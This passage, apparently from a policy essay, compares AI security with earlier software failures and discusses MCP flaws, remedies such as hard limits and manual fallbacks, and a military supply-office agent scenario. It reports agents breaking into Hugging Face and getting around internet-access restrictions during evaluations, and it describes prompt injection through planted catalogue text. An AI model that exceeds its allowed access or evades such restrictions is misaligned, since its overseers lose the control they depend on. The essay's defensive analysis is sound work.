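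Comiter therefore wants organisations to ask five questions before they build an AI system:

1. What value would it add?
2. How easily could an enemy attack it?
3. How much damage would an attack do?
4. What would it cost to go without the system?
5. Is there another way to do the job?

The answers might justify full autonomy, AI under human supervision or no AI at all. A filter for extremist posts is fairly easy to justify, because the worst an attack can do is leave the website as it would be without a filter. A program that identifies enemy aircraft by radar is more doubtful. The enemy owns the aircraft, so it can collect the same data and practise attacks on its own model, even if the air force keeps the original secure.

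Comiter would make such precautions compulsory for government and high-risk private uses, and a condition of selling AI to the government. He also advises against sharing the data behind critical systems, but Hegseth pushes for more sharing in his memorandum of January 2026.

Bucknall and colleagues start with how hard it was for engineers to add security to the internet after people had adopted it. Encryption for web pages became a standard in 2000, but in 2017 half the most popular websites still did not use it by default. The technology worked, but certificates cost money and installation was difficult. Encryption spread after a new service made certificates cheap and easy to get, browsers began to warn users about unencrypted pages, and the US government required it on federal websites.

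They see similar conditions around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic released in November 2024 to let AI agents use outside tools. In April 2026 the company OX Security reported that MCP's official software passed certain start-up commands to the operating system without checking them, so an attacker who could alter a configuration file might run their own program. Anthropic replied that MCP assumes those files are trustworthy, and left the safeguards to developers who build on it. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing tool of that type from starting until its author published a new file.

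Bucknall and colleagues suggest free scanning software, automatic warnings about unverified tools, and purchasing rules that require verification. They concede that they have not measured whether MCP already has a security deficit, and that many weaknesses in the agents themselves have no robust technical fix.

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod blame missing specifications. Engineers usually describe what a program should do in ordinary prose, which a computer cannot check, and then test the program on a few examples. The two researchers recommend specifications precise enough for a computer to decide whether any observed behaviour is allowed. A specification for a payment program might require that the money leaving all accounts equal the money arriving. Developers can write simple rules like this now. More ambitious ones need shared groundwork, such as exact descriptions of common programming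 languages, and no single company would gain enough to pay for it all. The researchers also expect that people who rely on AI to write code will lose the skills to repair it.

Danzig (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security*, warned that American officials urgently needed to prepare for AI's effects on cybersecurity. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he explained that AI automates both attacking and repairing software, so whoever uses it first gains a large but brief advantage. He compared officials who wait for more powerful AI to members of the Joint Staff in the 1990s who wanted to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat rather than vaccinate troops against anthrax. He recommended more expertise among senior officials and closer ties with AI companies, with regulation if cooperation fails.

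### How far AI resembles earlier computers

Flaws are harder to find and fix in AI than in ordinary software. The Patriot's engineers could identify the arithmetic that made its clock drift and correct it. A developer who learns that a model follows hidden instructions has no faulty line to correct, and can only retrain the model and test whether it follows them less often. Comiter overstates the contrast a little, because some older machines also had weaknesses that no simple patch could fix, such as controllers designed to carry out any command. One advantage of AI is that a company running a model on its own servers can update it for all its customers at once, whereas the Patriot correction had to travel to Saudi Arabia and arrived a day late.

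It is also harder to specify what an AI system should do. Engineers can write a rule that a ship's control program must reject a zero, but they can't write an exact definition of a fair summary of ten bids. Parnas raised a similar objection to the missile shield in 1985, but the problem is more common with AI because people often use language models for tasks they cannot define exactly. Engineers can still specify the software around the model. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod suggest, for example, proving that the program meant to confine an untrusted AI system does so. The proof would make an escape much less likely, though it would not improve the system's advice.

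Dependence on AI can probably form faster too. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, the small programs that give agents access to tools, about 15 months after MCP's release. The internet took about 20 years to reach a comparable number of computers. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because publishing a small program is much easier than installing a computer, and many of the programs may have few users. The Pentagon's six-month plan to remove Claude is better evidence that an organisation can quickly come to rely on a model. For now, though, many offices still employ people who did the work before AI, which puts them in a better position than Wall Street in the 1960s, when the clerks had already failed to keep up.

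AI depends on shared suppliers much as earlier computers did. A fault in a popular AI model could spread as widely as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. Eight companies appoint all but one of the board members at the foundation that oversees MCP, and everyone who leads the protocol works for one of those companies. Comiter points out that a specialist supplier may be able to afford better protection than its customers could, but that a successful attack on its model would affect them all. Bucknall and colleagues add that a small group might be able to impose security improvements, but could also refuse to make them.

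AI clearly poses a greater risk than earlier software of acting against its operator's intent. Knight's forgotten program also did what nobody at the firm wanted, but it repeated a fixed routine, whereas an agent can look for a way around an obstacle. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three more cases in which models had reached the internet and accessed outside systems. War on the Rocks reports that two of the affected organisations had not detected this themselves.

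These incidents happened during evaluations, so they are weak evidence about how often an agent doing office work would exceed its instructions. They still matter for security because most defences protect against faults and intruders, not against an agent that misuses a valid login.

### Five remedies

Each of the following remedies worked in at least one earlier case, but under conditions that AI may not meet.

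| Remedy | Case that supports it | Why it worked there |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before use | Certification of airliner software | The regulator could refuse approval, and engineers could trace each requirement to the code |
| Limits on authority and speed | The five-second trading pause in Chicago during the Flash Crash | The pause did not depend on the trading programs that it stopped |
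| A manual fallback | Ukraine's restoration of power in 2015 | The switches still worked by hand, and crews had practice |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Israeli data on the Patriot's clock, which led to corrected software in five days | The Israelis had attached recorders, and the army's Patriot office could make the correction |
| Liability for suppliers | American banks that had to disprove customers' complaints about cash machines | The banks could reduce the fraud themselves |

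**Limits** on what an agent can do should transfer best, because engineers can enforce them without understanding the model. They have to put each limit in separate software that the agent can't change, and connect that software to the system that sends orders, a connection Knight failed to make.

Requiring a person's approval is a weaker limit. Danzig told ChinaTalk that people already exaggerate how much humans decide. A president with 30 minutes to respond to a nuclear attack would rely on satellites and computer models that he would probably not understand. A clerk who approves an AI agent's orders after reading only the agent's summary has a similar problem.

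**Independent testing** carries over only in part. Testers can find dangerous behaviour in a model, but they can't trace each requirement to the code, and they have to repeat the tests for each new version. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit advanced models for government cybersecurity tests up to 30 days before release. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities* reports that participation is voluntary, that the government cannot block a release, and that an earlier draft had said 90 days. Since Hegseth wants the military to be able to deploy a new model within 30 days after release, troops could be using one within 60 days of its first government test.

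The government's framework for assessing models' cyber abilities is also classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a project that aims to add independent assessment, which would give outsiders some way to judge whether the government had tested a model well.

The lesson of keeping a **manual fallback** carries over well to work that people did until recently. It doesn't help with work that people never did at the required speed, such as checking millions of card payments for fraud. Frequent blackouts gave Ukrainian crews practice, but staff in an office whose AI works reliably won't get that practice unless managers schedule it.

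**Incident reporting** could be more useful for AI than it was for the Patriot, because so many organisations use the same models. The Israeli reports were voluntary, but American commanders had declined to attach recorders, which is a good argument for making reporting mandatory. A reporting rule also has to require records of what each agent read and did, because organisations can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Investigators need suitable tools too. When Hugging Face studied its own break-in, safety controls on the commercial AI services it tried blocked the work, so it used a Chinese model.

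**Liability for suppliers** has the weakest support. The banks operated the cash machines, so their case supports holding whoever can prevent a loss liable for it, and that may not be the supplier. When an AI agent causes harm, the model's developer, the maker of a connected tool and the office that gave the agent its login can all blame one another. In its reply to OX Security, Anthropic left the safeguards to other developers, and lawmakers writing a liability law would have to decide whether that was fair.

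Comiter proposes that regulators be more lenient towards an organisation that honestly tried to assess the risks before an attack. This would reward care, but organisations might also earn leniency through paperwork like Knight's review of its own controls.

### An AI agent in a military supply office

Suppose a military supply office has 20 clerks who each handle 100 requests for spare parts a day, or 2,000 in total. Its commander wants an AI agent to read the requests and suppliers' catalogues, choose the parts and place the orders. The four questions from the earlier cases would have these answers:

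1. **Was there a warning before dependence?** Yes, about prompt injection.
2. **Would adoption go ahead anyway?** Probably, because department policy favours it. The office also has a good reason, since faster orders keep vehicles running.
3. **Could people still use the old method?** At first they could. If the office cut its staff to four clerks, they could handle 400 requests a day by hand while the other 1,600 waited. That would be acceptable only if no more than 400 were urgent.
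4. **Would repair come before a loss?** That depends on what the office does before it gives the agent any authority.

Testers from outside the office could start by hiding instructions in mock catalogues. If none of 300 independent attempts succeeded, a standard statistical rule would give 95 per cent confidence that such attempts succeed less than about 1 per cent of the time:

3 ÷ 300 = 1 per cent

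Real attackers may be more inventive than the testers, and even if only 1 per cent of attacks succeed, an attacker who keeps trying would probably get through. A clean test result would therefore justify a trial, but not unlimited authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends building tests for particular defence uses into the department's normal evaluations, so an office like this would not have to write its own tests.

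The limits would matter more than the tests. If the agent could place one $5,000 order every second, it could spend this much in an hour:

3,600 × $5,000 = $18 million

Suppose the office normally spends $160,000 a day. Separate software could restrict the agent to approved suppliers, known delivery addresses and $200,000 a day, with a clerk placing any orders beyond that. The agent could also leak information, and a list of the parts each unit needs could help an enemy work out where the units are preparing to fight. The agent should therefore be able to message only approved suppliers, and each supplier should see only its own orders.

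To keep the fallback usable, the clerks could work without the agent one day a month, handling only urgent requests that day. The office would save every document the agent read and every order it placed. It would report any successful attack to the model's supplier and other supply offices within a day. Its contract could make the supplier pay for losses if an update caused the model to fail tests it had passed before. The office would remain responsible for the permissions it had granted.

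The commander could also let the agent draft orders without placing them. If each clerk could check 500 drafts a day, four clerks could check all 2,000, so the office would save as much labour and the clerks would stay familiar with the work. But in an eight-hour day, each clerk would have less than a minute per order. That might be enough to notice a strange address or an absurd quantity, but a well-disguised attack could get through, so the office would still need the automatic limits.

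### Developers ask for a slower pace

The companies that sold earlier computers rarely asked to slow down, but in 2026 several AI developers did. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent got around a restriction on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to control its pace.

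President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

The pauses are evidence that developers sometimes act before a catastrophe, although OpenAI had already had one serious incident. But they depend on the companies' judgement, and a company that is ahead may have a commercial reason to want its rivals to slow down. The accord resembles the SEC's voluntary Automation Review Policy, which took more than 20 years to be replaced with binding rules. An external auditor could be useful sooner than that if some authority had the power to act on a bad report.

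Danzig's argument is a good reason not to slow AI adoption everywhere. An enemy with capable AI will look for flaws in old software whether or not the software's owners use AI to repair them. The National Academies warn that without AI defences, critical infrastructure would be exposed to automated attacks on a scale people could not handle. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges the United States to spread these tools quickly and pair them with an effective repair process.

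This is a strong case for using AI to find and fix flaws, but a much weaker one for letting AI agents control pumps, payments or weapons, because each of those agents gives an enemy a new target. Finding flaws faster also does little good if nobody repairs them. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* says the new models have sped up discovery but not repair, and that the US government has concentrated on restricting models instead of helping infrastructure operators. A small waterworks with no security staff may need a technician to make repairs more than it needs help finding additional flaws.

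Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive national strategy for AI. The history of satellite-guided bombs supports both Jackson and Danzig, because it made sense to buy the bombs early, and the most damaging delay was in repairing a system already in use.
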